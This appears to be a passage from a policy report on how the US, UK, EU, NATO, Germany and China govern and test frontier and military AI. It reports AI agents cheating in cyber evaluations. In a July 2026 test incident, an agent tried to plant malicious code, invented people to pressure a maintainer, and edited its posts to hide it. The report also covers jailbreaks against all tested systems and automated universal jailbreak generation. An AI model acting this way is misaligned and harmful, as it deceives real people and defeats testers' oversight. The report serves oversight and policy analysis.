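Congress could suspend these duties by passing the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act could displace all three frontier laws, though not state laws of general application. Supporters want a single national standard instead of separate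 state standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that Congress should leave the state laws alone unless it enacts mandatory standards, thorough testing and a clear procedure for restricting dangerous models.

Legislators tried to use the 2026 defence act to override state AI laws but dropped the attempt, even though Trump supported it, according to MeriTalk. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that supporters might try again in the 2027 act. If they succeeded without adding federal duties, developers could end up with no legal duty to report serious incidents to either the states or the federal government.

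## What other governments require

Britain, like the United States, sets its rules for military AI mainly inside the defence ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) binds everyone in the ministry who develops, buys or uses AI. It covers target-recognition software and language models for personnel work, but not search engines, predictive text or office assistants whose output carries little risk.

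### Britain's JSP 936

Unlike NSM-25, JSP 936 has no list of banned uses. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, so engineers could probably make almost any idea acceptable. JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has opposed in international talks. In practice the two countries' policies may differ little, because the ministry wants people to exercise that control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

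Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other main branch, which can delegate the decision |

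Teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards were in place and working as intended. Suppose the Army wants software that picks out vehicles for an artillery unit. The team thinks the risk is severe but expects a second operator to catch most mistakes, so it rates the risk moderate. The Army can then approve its own software. If operators turn out to be too rushed to check, the Army will have made a decision that belonged with the Second Permanent Secretary. Software used in applying force also merits "special attention" from the ministry's AI policy unit, though the wording can be read as requiring a referral only when the rating is high.

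Each main branch of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have proper checks. When a system moves from developers to a fighting unit, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. The branch's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can examine. The UK Defence Journal reported that every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its officer by the time of a 2025 progress report.

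Before using a system, teams must set performance targets for the conditions it will work in, and show that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the danger of failure. If the AI replaces people, the team must consider whether the standard those people met is still good enough. Staff must also label documents and images that AI helped to produce. That goes further than NSM-25, which required a warning only on intelligence reports based solely on AI. If a system is causing severe harm, or is about to do significant harm, staff must stop using or developing it until they can manage the risk.

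The ministry admits that much of this is an "ideal end state". A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. The detailed toolkit for rating risks is not public, so outsiders can see who approves a critical system but not how a team decides whether its system is critical.

### NATO and the Political Declaration

In October 2021, NATO's members adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These resemble the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, with lawfulness added. Each country applies them through its own rules, and NATO cannot punish a member that ignores them.

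The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy extends beyond the alliance. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications" such as weapons, train users, test each system throughout its life and be able to switch off any system that does not behave as intended. Most of this was already Pentagon policy, so endorsing the declaration meant fewer changes for the United States than for other countries.

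The declaration is not a treaty and has no inspections. The February version called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. Their armed forces are among those whose conduct would matter most in a large war. The United States has since withheld its support from some similar texts. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

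### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union leaves military AI to its member states. Its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. If an army lends its facial recognition software to the police for a football match, the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes, and the Act applies to the police use.

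A general-purpose model on public sale is not exclusively military, even if soldiers use it too, so its developer has duties under the Act. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it passes the threshold or knows that it will, and must:

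- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The Act's recitals name CBRN risks among those to consider. A code of practice published in July 2025 requires developers that sign it to assess every such model for CBRN risk, help with cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and to send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

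These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

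The Commission does not license models, and a developer can release one without waiting for the Commission's response. The developer also runs the main tests, so the system depends on officials who can recognise a weak test from a written description. But European officials who find a dangerous model have a legal power to act and a published procedure to follow, whereas American officials restricted Fable 5 without a published procedure or a law written for the purpose.

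### What the British institute has found

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, Shepparton News reported. The government set it up in November 2023 to give governments what the institute calls "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

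The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports its newest result, from hacking tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network has stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April, and no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

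Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. Real networks could be harder to break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. That price may be the most worrying figure, because if other runs cost about the same and nobody noticed the failures, a model that succeeded only once in 20 attempts could still break in for just $1,000 per success.

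Downloadable models are also catching up in hacking. They now lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. If the current lag holds, one of them could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

Safeguards have improved, though the UK's AI Security Institute has bypassed those of every system it has tested. The time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about 40 times as long, with a later generation of models, according to the UK government's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Two months later, the institute described an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do this work, the time experts need is a less useful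 measure of safety.

The institute has studied removing dangerous biological data before training as a safeguard for models that people can download. In October 2026 it reported that this worked well on protein models and did little harm to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

In July the institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a successful attack.

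### When the tester cannot block a release

The institute has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), companies respond to the institute's findings by strengthening their safeguards or considering the results when they decide on a release, and the institute uses the findings to brief the government's security agencies.

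Zero Energy shows how the last of these can work. The public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra when the results came out. But the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on hacking and had helped plan the institute's harder simulations, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Such a warning helps organisations even if the developer does nothing.

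It would help less with a biological threat, because a hospital cannot install an update against a new virus, so nearly everything would depend on the developer's response. A developer can also end its agreement, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. American export controls like those on Fable 5 could cut off British testers too.

The government seems content with this arrangement. In September the Prime Minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, said that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

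### The incident of July 2026

Testing models without their safeguards is itself risky. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise 122 times in total, with access to the open internet. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

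In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so, and in some runs, faulty instructions led it to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The institute found no resulting harm, and could not say how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

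Staff noticed only because security software flagged unusual traffic, and they shut down the runs within an hour. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

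The institute published all this within weeks, which is a good argument for letting testers publish freely. The incident also strengthens the case for secure facilities, because any government that asks for models with their safeguards removed needs to be able to contain them. That includes governments whose institutes are newer and less experienced than the British one.

### Germany's new institute

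Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, carrying out a commitment the country made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Many Germans first heard of the idea during a debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks, according to Wählisch (2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

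Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the country's AI safety institute would follow the British model (DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026)). The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" body made up of the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks (*Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026)).

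The institute is supposed to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Wählisch wrote in September that the government had yet to settle many of the questions that will determine what the institute can achieve. One is how it will get access to unreleased models. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access, so Germany will probably need agreements with companies, or an arrangement with Brussels or London. On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together.

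### China

China has published diplomatic positions on military AI, but no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. It has not made public how its armed forces test AI or who has to approve an autonomous weapon.

China's stated positions on military AI leave it a lot of freedom. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that have all of several features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they can learn to do things their makers did not expect. The loitering munition in the earlier example leaves people out of the final decision, but it would fall outside that definition because it can only fly for 40 minutes and does not learn. In a 2021 position paper, China called on governments to keep weapons under human control and not to pursue "absolute military advantage" through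 AI. President Xi's reported agreements with Presidents Biden and Trump on the human role in military decisions are just as general.

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. A technical document of February 2024 sets a kind of pass mark that American rules lack. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The forbidden questions are mostly about political content, discrimination and other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be excellent at hacking. The measures also exempt AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they would not apply to most military and intelligence uses.

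The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but it is guidance and has no penalties. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published its own tests of frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks in July 2025. The government may also test Chinese models in secret. If it does, the results have not stopped companies from publishing the weights of models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of those models comes from American and British tests.

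### Who tests, and by what right

| Government and subject | Who tests | When | By what right | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, frontier models | CAISI, and the NSA for hacking | Before and after release | Companies' consent | Mainly those on Chinese models |
| Britain, frontier models | AI Security Institute | Before and after release | Companies' consent | Many, especially on hacking |
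| European Union, frontier models | The developer; the Commission may also test | Before release and afterwards | AI Act | The Act does not require full publication |
| Germany, frontier models | AI Safety and Security Institute | Not yet clear | No power to demand a model is known | None known so far |
| China, public AI services | The provider or an outside assessor, with review by regulators | Before launch | Interim measures of 2023 | Lists of registered services, but not test results |
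| United States, autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Before fielding and after changes | Directive 3000.09 | Rarely |
| Britain, military AI | Project teams in the Ministry of Defence and their suppliers | Throughout a system's life | JSP 936 | Rarely |
| China, military AI | Not public | Not public | Not public | No |
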